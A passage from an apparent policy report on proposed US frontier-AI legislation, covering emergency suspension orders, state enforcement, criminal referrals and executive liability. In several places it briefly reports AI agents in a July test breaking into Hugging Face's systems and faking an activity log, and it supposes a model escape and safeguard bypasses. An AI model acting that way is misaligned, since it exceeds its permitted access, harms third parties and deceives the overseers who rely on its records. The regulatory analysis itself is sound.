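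States might also have trouble opting in. They are supposed to do so through regulations written by the under secretary, but the bill says only that the under secretary "may" write them. A state could argue that it has the right to opt in anyway, but settling that might take months. The under secretary and the U.S. attorney general can also demand an auditor's unredacted report and supporting evidence, but the bill doesn't clearly give states the same access.

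A state that couldn't use the federal law might have few other laws to rely on. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the bill's preemption clause. General laws, such as nuisance law, would survive, but they don't require anyone to report an incident within 72 hours.

Developers also have reasonable complaints, since nothing in the bill stops ten states from suing over the same late report, and it doesn't specify which government would keep the money. A company facing a huge fine would surely also argue that only officials who answer to the president may collect federal fines. A federal judge in Florida accepted a similar argument in 2024 against private whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf. The argument may not succeed against states, because Congress has let them enforce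 some federal consumer laws since the 1990s.

The state route is worth keeping, with some changes. Congress should require the opt-in rules, limit each violation to one state lawsuit, and require a judge to review any federal settlement that would end a state's case. It should also let the AI office sue if the Justice Department hasn't acted within 45 days, as the FTC can. The 45-day rule wouldn't make enforcement independent, because the president could still fire the head of the office, but it would help when the department was merely busy or didn't understand the case.

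### Vague terms after *Loper Bright*

In court, the government also has to persuade the judge that it has read the law correctly. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), although Congress can still expressly leave some choices to an agency.

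The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" for its test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk. If a fine depended on the under secretary's reading of that phrase, a judge could reject the reading, and a jury might then have to weigh the benefits against the risk itself. The developer could also argue that it had no fair warning of what level was acceptable.

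The July bill mostly avoids this problem because its fines for very large developers cover specific duties, such as hiring an auditor, giving it access and answering its reports on time. But they don't cover failure to reach an acceptable level of mitigation. If an auditor reported that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the developer could file every response on time and owe no fine.

The under secretary could partly close this gap through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the bill expressly tells that official to write. A rule could require developers to disconnect a test environment from the internet before switching off a model's hacking safeguards. Judges would probably accept such a rule if it stayed within the topics the bill lists, and a jury could decide fairly easily whether a company had followed it.

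## When could the government order a developer to stop?

A fine comes after the violation, and a penalty case that goes to trial takes around three years. That is far too slow if a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the developer can't recall weights that others have copied. The threat of a fine also may not deter a developer that believes its model is safe, and the agency can't fine a developer that has followed every rule.

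Regulators of other dangerous industries can issue emergency orders, which suspend or restrict an activity at once, before a full hearing or trial. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce secretary this power.

### A suspension, day by day

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary could act when a developer's work on a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The timeline below assumes that the bill is law and that an auditor concludes on Monday, May 1, 2028, that a developer's work on a model presents this risk. The secretary chooses the dates of the two orders, and the other dates are the latest the bill allows.

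| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | The auditor decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| May 4 | The auditor's 72 hours to refer the matter run out; the secretary serves a provisional order the same day |
| May 7 | The secretary must have sent Congress a copy |
| May 14 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| June 13 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the developer asked on May 14 |
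| June 16 | The secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would lapse; the developer can now sue |
| June 26 | The court must have set a schedule, if the developer sued on June 16 |
| September 14 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close, the secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. The secretary must also consult the under secretary for AI security, who would have the technical staff, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

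At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the developer is appealing to the person who issued the order. The developer can shorten the suspension a little by asking for a hearing on the first day. The secretary would then have to decide by June 3, and the provisional order would lapse a week later. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

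No court may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the order lapse on June 18, it seems that no court could ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. The bill also requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. An official could therefore use a provisional order to delay a disfavored company's launch by six weeks and leave little public record, although several committees of Congress would know. The secretary couldn't issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

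Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is a lenient test for the agency, and doesn't reassess the risk. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

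The Constitution allows officials to act before a hearing in a real emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Interior Department halt dangerous surface mining immediately. That law also let a mine operator request temporary relief, get a decision within five days, and challenge that decision in court. But under the FRONTIER Act, a developer subject to a provisional order could wait more than six weeks to see a judge, so it would have a respectable argument that the Act denies due process.

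### What an order would cover

An order could suspend all or part of a model's training, release or internal use. For example, the secretary could let a developer keep testing a model but forbid giving it internet access, or allow sales to hospitals but not to the public. Every order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would make the model safe enough.

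Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers copies of the model that the developer fine-tunes, compresses or merges with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Without this clause, a developer could make a small change and release the result under a new name.

An emergency order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly help them do what the order forbids. Anyone else who downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them, so for a model with public weights, the order works only if it comes before release. A developer might also claim that a ban on publishing weights violates its freedom of speech. A federal appeals court has treated source code as protected speech, but it is unsettled whether weights are protected too.

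The bill is less clear about how large and how close the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm can be years away. A model that could help someone make a weapon presents a risk today even if nobody has tried to use it that way. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, since Congress would be unlikely to use the word for harm with no expected date, but a developer could not be sure of that in advance.

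The size requirement is much stricter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the bill's categories of reportable incident don't require harm, while the government can act only on very large events. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. But to stop OpenAI's next test, the secretary would have had to find a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Officials could have argued that hundreds of loose hacking agents posed such a risk, but their evidence would have been five breached datasets and no injuries.

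Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November article on a risk management site, asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The FRONTIER Act only partly specifies that evidence. If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 doesn't require the secretary to publish any, and a secretary who publishes none has more freedom. Congress should require the methods within a year, with at least one practice shutdown at each very large developer.

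### The export controls of June 2026

The government has already used export controls to take a frontier model off the market without any of these procedures. Anthropic traced the June 12 controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

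The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. That is why some accounts describe a ban on foreigners and others a shutdown. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models. A partial order under the FRONTIER Act that restricts only some users could also become a total shutdown if the company can't tell users apart.

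Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the action as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports, without first writing a general rule. This detail is less certain because Mills's article appeared on a small news site, and Roll Call confirms the controls but not the form they took. An is-informed letter would fit the speed of the action and its single recipient.

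A letter of this kind is fast, and it may have been justified in June. But export law exempts most of the department's licensing decisions from the ordinary rules on public procedure and judicial review. Anthropic had no right to a hearing within 30 days, and the restriction had no expiry date. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act looks fairly protective of developers by comparison.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken on that ground, and a later law would create an exception only if it expressly mentioned section 8. The Supreme Court has supported limits like this one. In 1952, it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, partly because Congress had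 considered granting such a power and decided not to.

However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason the government gives. Officials could say they were restricting a model because foreign intelligence services might use it, or because its safeguards were weak, without mentioning catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason. The June controls might well have survived that test, since the reported worry was about finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials should not be able to avoid a hearing by claiming that the danger is smaller. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any order that suspends a model for safety or security reasons, with a separate section for classified evidence.

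### Other proposals for stopping a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, Roll Call reported. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents count. The agency knows how to respond to a hack but has much less reason to know whether a model can help design a biological virus.

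The bill's most useful provision may be its requirement that developers of the most powerful models be able to shut them down. The fine would be up to $2 million a day for lacking that ability, and ten times as much for ignoring a shutdown order. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, less than the 72 hours that an auditor would have under the FRONTIER Act just to refer a danger. A federal order would probably come too late to stop an incident like that, so the developer has to be able to stop its own agents.

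If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they might conflict. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would probably block Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown on grounds of catastrophic risk unless the other bill named section 8.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, after the company had circulated it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage on state laws that it called "not precise enough". The company has an obvious interest in making a shutdown harder, but it had also just lost two models for part of June without a hearing, and that experience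 could reasonably lead someone to want a court involved.

The Senate negotiators' September draft seems to fall between these positions. It would let the government block a release first and face a court challenge afterward. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Like voluntary pre-release testing, a power to block releases would have missed the July break-in.

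The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. That wording is closer to the ordinary meaning of an emergency than the FRONTIER Act's definition. The sponsors promise due process but have yet to publish the deadlines and standards of proof that would determine how much protection it gives developers.

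Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, a developer could not release an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains. This would make emergency orders less necessary, because the developer would have to satisfy the government before release and the government wouldn't have to prove danger in a hurry. However, every release would be delayed, including the many that would have been harmless.

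### Corrective orders

Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act adds corrective orders for problems that are not emergencies. The July version offers few options between fining a developer for breaking a rule and ordering it to stop. For instance, Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion by the time OpenAI understood what its agents had done in July. A secretary might have struggled to call the remaining danger imminent, but it would have been sensible to require OpenAI to fix its sandbox before the next hacking test.

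Mine safety enforcement is a good model for an AI agency. An inspector who finds a violation writes a citation with a deadline for fixing it. If the operator misses the deadline without a good reason for an extension, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area until the repair is complete. An AI agency could similarly give a developer ten days to isolate a test network, and suspend only that kind of test if the developer missed the deadline. A developer should be able to challenge a corrective order in court before it takes effect, since the deadline leaves time for review.

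### How other regulators stop dangerous activity

Federal safety agencies differ a good deal in how quickly they can act and who checks them.

| Regulator | Test for immediate action | Who reviews it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration, against a pilot's or airline's certificate | Safety in the air requires immediate action | A separate agency, within 5 days of a request | Regularly, mostly against individuals |
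| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | A hearing officer or board within the commission | Rarely against a running reactor |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration | A condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it | An independent commission, while the order stays in force | Hundreds of times in many years |
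| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | A similar danger at an ordinary workplace | A federal judge, before any order | Rarely |

A pilot who loses a license through an emergency order has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the pilot's whole appeal within 60 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer would wait far longer for a review by anyone outside the Commerce Department. The FAA can also ground a whole type of airliner, but it has done so only a few times in the past half-century.

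The phrase "adequate evidence" in the FRONTIER Act also appears in the nuclear commission's rules, which let a company challenge an immediate order by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The commission has explained adequate evidence as trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges. That is much like the probable cause police need for an arrest, and less than a civil plaintiff has to prove. If Congress means the same thing for AI, it should put this definition in the bill.

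The nuclear commission rarely needs to order a running reactor to shut down, partly because each plant's license already sets the conditions under which the operator must do so. If a backup cooling pump fails, for example, the license may give the operator 72 hours to repair it or begin shutting down. Nobody has to persuade the commission that an accident is imminent. Developers' safety frameworks could work the same way. A developer that lost the ability to monitor its agents would have to stop running them until monitoring worked again, and the government would act only if the developer failed to stop. Engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models, so the first conditions would have to be simple ones about logs, internet access and security, not predictions of what a model might do.

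The comparison between mining and ordinary workplaces is the most relevant to Anthropic's draft. A mine inspector who sees a roof about to collapse can order everyone out immediately. An inspector who sees an unsupported trench at a building site can post a notice and urge the employer to clear it, but if the employer refuses, the government has to ask a judge for an order. Few of these cases reach court, and the usual explanation is that employers tend to cooperate once an inspector has pointed out the danger. But an employer that clears a trench loses an afternoon of work, while an AI developer that stops might lose its lead over a competitor, so it is less safe to assume that the developer would cooperate voluntarily.

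### Wrongful shutdown or dangerous delay?

An agency with emergency powers can mistakenly stop a safe model or fail to stop a dangerous one. Suppose the five very large developers each release six models a year, and officials wrongly see an imminent danger in 5% of the safe ones. They would issue about 15 wrongful orders in a decade. If only one of the decade's 300 models is dangerous, nearly all of the orders will be mistakes.

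Whether that is acceptable depends on what the orders stop. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 45-day delay to a new model that would have added 4% to revenue costs about $250 million. Fifteen such delays cost about $3.7 billion, a reasonable price for preventing one $50 billion disaster. But if each order shut down all of the developer's products, it would cost about $6.2 billion, and 15 would cost more than $90 billion. Lost revenue is a crude measure, since some customers would switch to a competitor while others, such as a hospital that relied on the model, might suffer more than the developer did. A disaster could also be much worse than $50 billion. Still, the example suggests that officials should be able to delay an unreleased model on fairly weak evidence, but should need much stronger evidence to switch off one that millions of people use.

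Going to court first can be quick. In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing from the other side. The bigger problem is that the judge would have to assess a technical claim about a model in a few hours, possibly from classified evidence, and might refuse the order if the government's experts disagreed. Under a demanding standard of proof, judges could refuse in the unfamiliar cases that matter most.

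A better arrangement would let the Commerce secretary stop a model immediately, but give the developer a judge's ruling within about five days. The judge would decide only whether there was adequate evidence of an emergency, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless the court extended it. This would be nearly as fast as the FRONTIER Act and would remove the six weeks in which a secretary could act without court review. The court would need independent technical advisers arranged in advance, because five days is too short to find them.

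Courts can correct a wrongful order, but they rarely force an agency to act on a real danger when its officials have decided not to. Under the July bill, an auditor refers an imminent risk only to the Commerce secretary, who has no deadline for responding and answers to a president who may be close to the company. Miners' representatives can challenge a decision to lift an order that protects them, but the FRONTIER Act gives no comparable right to anyone outside the developer. Congress could require the secretary to answer each referral in writing within three days, with signed reasons for rejecting any warning, and to send a copy to the committees that already receive the orders.

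## When does a violation become a crime, and how does a case reach prosecutors?

A developer that ignored an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day under the July FRONTIER Act, and anyone who willfully defied the order could also go to prison. The bill creates no other crime. But other federal laws already make it a crime to lie to the government or destroy evidence, so even an agency with only civil powers would sometimes come across crimes.

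The agency could not bring charges itself, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, mostly through the 93 U.S. attorneys who run its offices around the country. This protects companies from being prosecuted just because the agency has lost patience with them. But the agency's most serious cases would depend on lawyers who may know very little about AI.

### A referral, step by step

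Suppose a developer tells the agency on May 10 that its engineers discovered an escape on May 8, which would put the report within the 72-hour deadline. A month later, an agency engineer finds an April 20 message in which the developer's staff discussed the escape.

The engineer takes the message to the agency's lawyers, who try to determine whether the date was a mistake or a lie. They look at who wrote the report, what that person had already read, and whether anyone changed the date in an earlier draft. They also tell the developer to preserve its records. If the evidence points to a lie, a senior official decides whether to refer the case.

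The referral is usually a letter or memo that summarizes the evidence, names possible witnesses and offenses, and describes any civil case. It might go to the U.S. attorney in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, or to a specialist section of the Justice Department in Washington.

Prosecutors can decline a case because the evidence is weak, a civil fine seems sufficient, or they are busy. A declination is not an acquittal, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Enforcement Vacuum Opens a Strategy Window for Defendants* points out, so prosecutors can still bring charges until the time limit runs out, usually five years after the crime.

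If prosecutors open a case, they typically gather evidence through a grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in secret, while FBI agents interview witnesses. The grand jury can subpoena documents and testimony, and normally hears only the government's side. At least 12 members must find probable cause before it issues an indictment, the formal charge that most federal felony cases require.

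Most defendants then plead guilty. A company may instead negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, as Boeing did in 2021. Prosecutors file a charge, and the company usually admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. If it keeps its promises for a set period, often three years, prosecutors drop the charge. Such an agreement could place an outside monitor in an AI laboratory without the risk of a trial, but the company would avoid a conviction.

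### Agencies with their own criminal investigators

The EPA, the FDA and the Commerce Department's export control bureau employ criminal investigators who can carry guns and execute search warrants. These agencies still need prosecutors to bring charges, but they can hand over a nearly complete case. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 187 new criminal cases and 156 defendants charged, the most since 2016.

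One of the EPA's largest recent cases began when the agency's testing exposed fraud at Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary. Hino had sold more than 105,000 vehicles and engines with misleading or fabricated emissions data. The fraud had gone on for more than a decade, according to a news story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump's EPA Claims Strong Enforcement. Data Tells Different Story*. An AI agency that never ran its own tests could easily miss fabricated safety results for as long.

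Neither the SEC nor the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, has criminal agents. The SEC relies heavily on the FBI. FERC sends suspected crimes and its evidence to the Justice Department, as the National Law Review's *FERC Issues Guidance on Treatment of Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2025) explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own Office of Investigations, which looks into deliberate wrongdoing and retaliation against whistleblowers, and refers suspected crimes. The office opened 90 cases and closed 98 in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

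An AI agency with about 50 employees probably shouldn't hire its own criminal investigators, since it might go years without enough work for them. The FBI already has agents who investigate computer crime. If the agency were part of the Commerce Department, it could also turn to that department's export enforcement agents, but Congress would have to extend their authority to the new AI law. The agency would still need at least one lawyer and one engineer who know how to preserve evidence, because a defense lawyer will ask who could have altered a log.

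### How many referrals lead to charges?

Prosecutors turn down most white-collar referrals. In the first half of fiscal 2025, they filed charges on 24% of them, compared with 65% of all referrals, according to TRAC, a research group that obtains prosecution records through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The white-collar rate had been between 30% and 50% since 1986.

The drop may partly reflect old cases. ProPublica reported that in February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to review every open case from before October 2022 and decide whether to close it. The department attributed a surge in declinations to cleaning up its data. The comparison with all referrals is also a little misleading, because a large share of them are immigration cases, which prosecutors seldom decline. For FBI referrals, which cover many kinds of crime, TRAC found that prosecutors charged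 961 defendants and closed 724 referrals without charges in May 2026, a prosecution rate of 57%.

Few defendants win once prosecutors have charged them. The table uses data from the Department of Justice's *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report* to show federal district court cases in fiscal 2025 by the agency that referred them.

| Referring agency | Cases filed | Defendants charged | Defendants whose cases ended | Found or pleaded guilty |
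|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department | 129 | 245 | 177 | 155 |
| EPA | 53 | 85 | 80 | 71 |
| Transportation Department | 25 | 34 | 19 | 16 |
| Commerce Department | 19 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| SEC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All agencies | 63,954 | 76,409 | 73,693 | 69,240 |

About 94% of defendants whose cases ended were convicted, and juries or judges acquitted only 176 people. Prosecutors do most of the screening before a case reaches court.

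The table understates what regulators contribute. U.S. attorneys filed 106 cases that year that were mainly about securities fraud. The SEC surely helped with many, but the records list none of them under the SEC. The count of 85 defendants in EPA cases is also far below the EPA's own count of 156, probably because the EPA includes cases it worked on with other agencies. Outsiders can't easily check this because the EPA no longer lists criminal cases in its public enforcement database, according to *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, a copy annotated by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental data.

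With only about five very large developers to watch, an AI agency might refer one case a year. If prosecutors filed charges in 24% to 50% of those cases, they would bring one prosecution every two to four years. That is too rarely for them to build much experience, so the Justice Department should probably assign AI referrals to one small team instead of whichever office is nearest.

### Crimes that need no new AI law

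Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law also covers voluntary statements, so although a developer can currently refuse to answer CAISI's questions, it can't lawfully lie when it answers.

Destroying evidence is more serious. A law Congress passed in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, allows up to 20 years in prison for falsifying or destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started. In the invented case, an executive would risk five years for signing the false date and 20 for deleting the April 20 message to hide the false date. Fraud laws could also apply if the company lied to investors or customers about its safeguards.

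These laws would fill some gaps in the FRONTIER Act. The bill sets no fine for an auditor that lies in an assessment report, but the report goes straight to the under secretary, so the auditor could face prosecution for a false statement. The bill's immunity for auditors covers claims for losses and would not prevent prosecution. A developer that lies in the public report accompanying a new model would be harder to prosecute. The bill punishes this only with a civil penalty, and a court might not treat a page on a company's website as a statement in a matter before an agency.

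Existing criminal laws are harder to apply to the behavior of AI agents. If agents faked an activity log, as OpenAI's did in July, and the developer unknowingly gave it to the government, no person would have lied. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access to a computer without authorization, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion into Hugging Face to its own test until Hugging Face had stopped it. Prosecutors would have a much better case against engineers who watched their agents break into another company's computers and let them continue.

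### What the bills would make a crime

| Bill | Criminal conduct | State of mind | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Violating an emergency order, or getting someone else to | Willful | 10 years and $1 million per violation |
| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | Releasing a model after the under secretary had prohibited it | Knowing | 10 years |
| S. 2938 (2025), and the same program in Senator Blackburn's draft (2026) | Unclear; at least $1 million a day for refusing to join the testing program or releasing a model without complying | None stated | No prison term |
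| Blackburn's draft, chatbot section | Offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or violence, or may solicit minors for sexual conduct | Knowing or reckless | $100,000 per offense; no prison term |

Under the July U.S. House text, a person could be guilty of violating an emergency order or of directing, inducing or procuring a violation. This would cover both a chief executive who orders a launch to go ahead and an engineer who knowingly carries out the instruction. The bill does not protect an engineer who refuses. An engineer who forgot to cancel a scheduled release would not have acted willfully, but the company could still owe the civil penalty.

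A criminal fine may exceed the $1 million limit because a general federal law lets courts fine a convicted defendant up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. If a developer earned an extra $164 million by defying an order for 30 days, the criminal fine could reach $328 million, slightly more than the $300 million civil maximum.

The crime covers provisional orders too, which creates a constitutional problem. If the Commerce secretary let a provisional order lapse, prosecutors could charge an executive with violating it even though no judge had examined the evidence behind it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when an agency's decision is a critical part of a criminal case, the defendant must have had a meaningful chance of judicial review. Congress should let defendants challenge the order at trial if no court has reviewed it.

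The FRONTIER Act provides for auditors' referrals to the attorney general "for enforcement action under this subsection", which contains only civil penalties and court orders, so a referral does not by itself start a criminal case. The attorney general could still pass evidence of a lie to criminal prosecutors.

The 2024 bill applied only to models that left the developer's custody, according to the U.S. Senate text. A company that kept running a prohibited model internally would have committed no crime. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could cover internal use. The 2024 bill also included prison as a penalty for anyone "determined to have knowingly deployed" a prohibited model, but it didn't specify who would make that determination, which only a criminal court could lawfully do.

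The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, and the matching section of Blackburn's Senate draft, on frontier models, leave unclear whether their fines are civil or criminal. Blackburn's draft uses "civil penalty" for companies that don't report AI's effects on jobs and "shall be fined" for its new chatbot crimes. Its frontier-model section also uses "shall be fined". The sponsor probably meant a civil penalty there, but unless a few words are added, a developer could argue that the section creates a crime, which the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

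### What did the executive know?

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to release a model that fails a certain safety test, and an executive releases one two days after staff sent an email reporting that it had failed. Whether the executive is guilty depends on the mental state (mens rea) that the statute requires.

| Standard | What prosecutors must prove about the executive |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about the executive's state of mind |
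| Negligence | A reasonably careful executive would have learned of the failure and stopped the release |
| Recklessness | The executive knew there was a substantial risk that the model had failed, and released it anyway |
| Knowledge | The executive knew that the model had failed |
| Willfulness | The executive knew this and also knew that the release was illegal |

An executive who read the email would be guilty under every standard except perhaps willfulness. One who never opened it would be safe from a charge that requires knowledge or willfulness, which gives managers an incentive not to ask. Courts reduce this incentive through the doctrine of "willful blindness." If the executive strongly suspected that the model had failed and told staff to stop sending test results, a jury could treat that as knowledge.

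Food and drug law goes much further. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs, although he had not personally taken part in the shipments. By five votes to four, the Court held that the law applied to anyone with a "responsible share" in the offense. The majority reasoned that customers can't protect themselves from bad drugs, so the burden should fall on those who can protect them.

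*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the idea to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors wrote to Park after finding rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and they found signs of rats again when they returned a few months later. Park testified that he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer can still raise the defense that prevention was impossible. Park's fines totaled $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

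Under this responsible corporate officer doctrine, the AI executive could be guilty without having opened the email. But the doctrine comes mainly from laws that don't require proof of intent. The FRONTIER Act's only crime requires willfulness, so holding a senior position would not be enough. Under that bill, releasing the model after the failed test would be a crime only if an emergency order forbade it. Without such an order, the company might owe a civil penalty for breaking its safety framework, but the executive would face prison only for a further act, such as telling the under secretary that the model had passed.

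Extending *Park* to AI seems too harsh for now, though it would make executives more attentive to safety problems. Everyone agrees that a food warehouse should have no rats, but competent engineers can disagree about whether a model has failed a safety test and how much that matters. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers a better approach. It makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false one carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so willfully carries up to 20. The FRONTIER Act makes auditors sign their reports but doesn't require a signature from any of the developer's executives. If a named executive had to certify each incident report and the results of each required safety test, that person would have a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

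### The 2025 order on overcriminalization

President Trump's executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, signed on May 9, 2025, calls criminal enforcement of federal regulations "disfavored" and recommends focusing on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. For strict liability offenses, it directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead.

The order lists four factors for agencies to consider before making a referral:

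- the harm the offense caused or risked
- what the suspect stood to gain
- whether the suspect had specialized knowledge or a license in the industry
- whether the suspect knew about the rule and knew that the conduct was unlawful

The factors would rarely protect a frontier developer. The possible harm and gain are large, and a company that builds frontier models can hardly deny having specialized knowledge. The order criticizes complicated rules for favoring large corporations with expensive lawyers over ordinary people, a concern that doesn't apply to the leading AI companies, which have plenty of lawyers.

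The order also covers less than its title suggests. A "criminal regulatory offense" is a regulation that the government can enforce with a criminal penalty. Lying to an agency is a crime that Congress created by statute, so the order doesn't discourage prosecuting it. A company that defied an emergency order would also be violating a statute and an instruction issued to that company, not a general regulation. The order exempts the enforcement of national security rules, which might include rules on models that can help build weapons. The order also gives defendants no rights enforceable in court.

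The order would matter more if Congress made it a crime to break the under secretary's rules. The under secretary would then have to state in each rule that violating it is a crime, cite the authorizing statute, and specify the mens rea for every element of the offense. A strict liability rule would also go to the White House for review. That review would add work under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines and give the president's staff a chance to weaken the rule.

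Agencies have mostly adopted the four factors with few changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) repeats them and applies them alongside the commission's referral agreement with the Justice Department. The EPA issued a similar notice that July, according to Mondaq's *EPA and Other Agencies Publish Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement*. The SEC's *Policy Statement Concerning Agency Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) adds whether the suspect is a repeat offender and whether criminal charges would give investors meaningful extra protection. It also considers whether the suspect knew the conduct would cause harm, even without knowing it was illegal. The SEC's version would suit an AI agency well, because an engineer or executive may understand a model's dangers without having read the latest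 rule.

In November 2025 the Justice Department told agencies that it would generally consider the same factors in its own decisions about prosecuting regulatory offenses, according to the department's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026). An agency that ignored them would therefore risk having prosecutors decline its cases.

It's too early to tell whether the order has reduced prosecutions. The EPA charged more defendants in fiscal 2025 than in any year since 2016, but the news story about Hino found that 75% of the EPA's 61 recently adjudicated criminal cases began before Trump's second term. Criminal cases take years, so any effect on convictions would come later.

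### Civil and criminal cases at the same time

The government can pursue a fine and a prosecution at the same time. For example, an AI agency might want a court order to make a developer fix its sandbox this month, while prosecutors spend two years investigating who lied about it. The rules for sharing evidence between the two cases are stricter in one direction than the other.

The agency can normally give prosecutors whatever it has collected. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the government had sued to seize products from Detroit Vital Foods and sent the company written questions. Prosecutors used a company officer's answers to help convict him and the company's president. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the officer could have invoked his own right against self-incrimination and refused to answer. Companies have no such right, so Detroit Vital Foods would then have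 had to find someone else who could answer without self-incrimination. The Court warned that it might rule differently if the government had brought the civil case only to get evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to tell the defendants that it was considering one.

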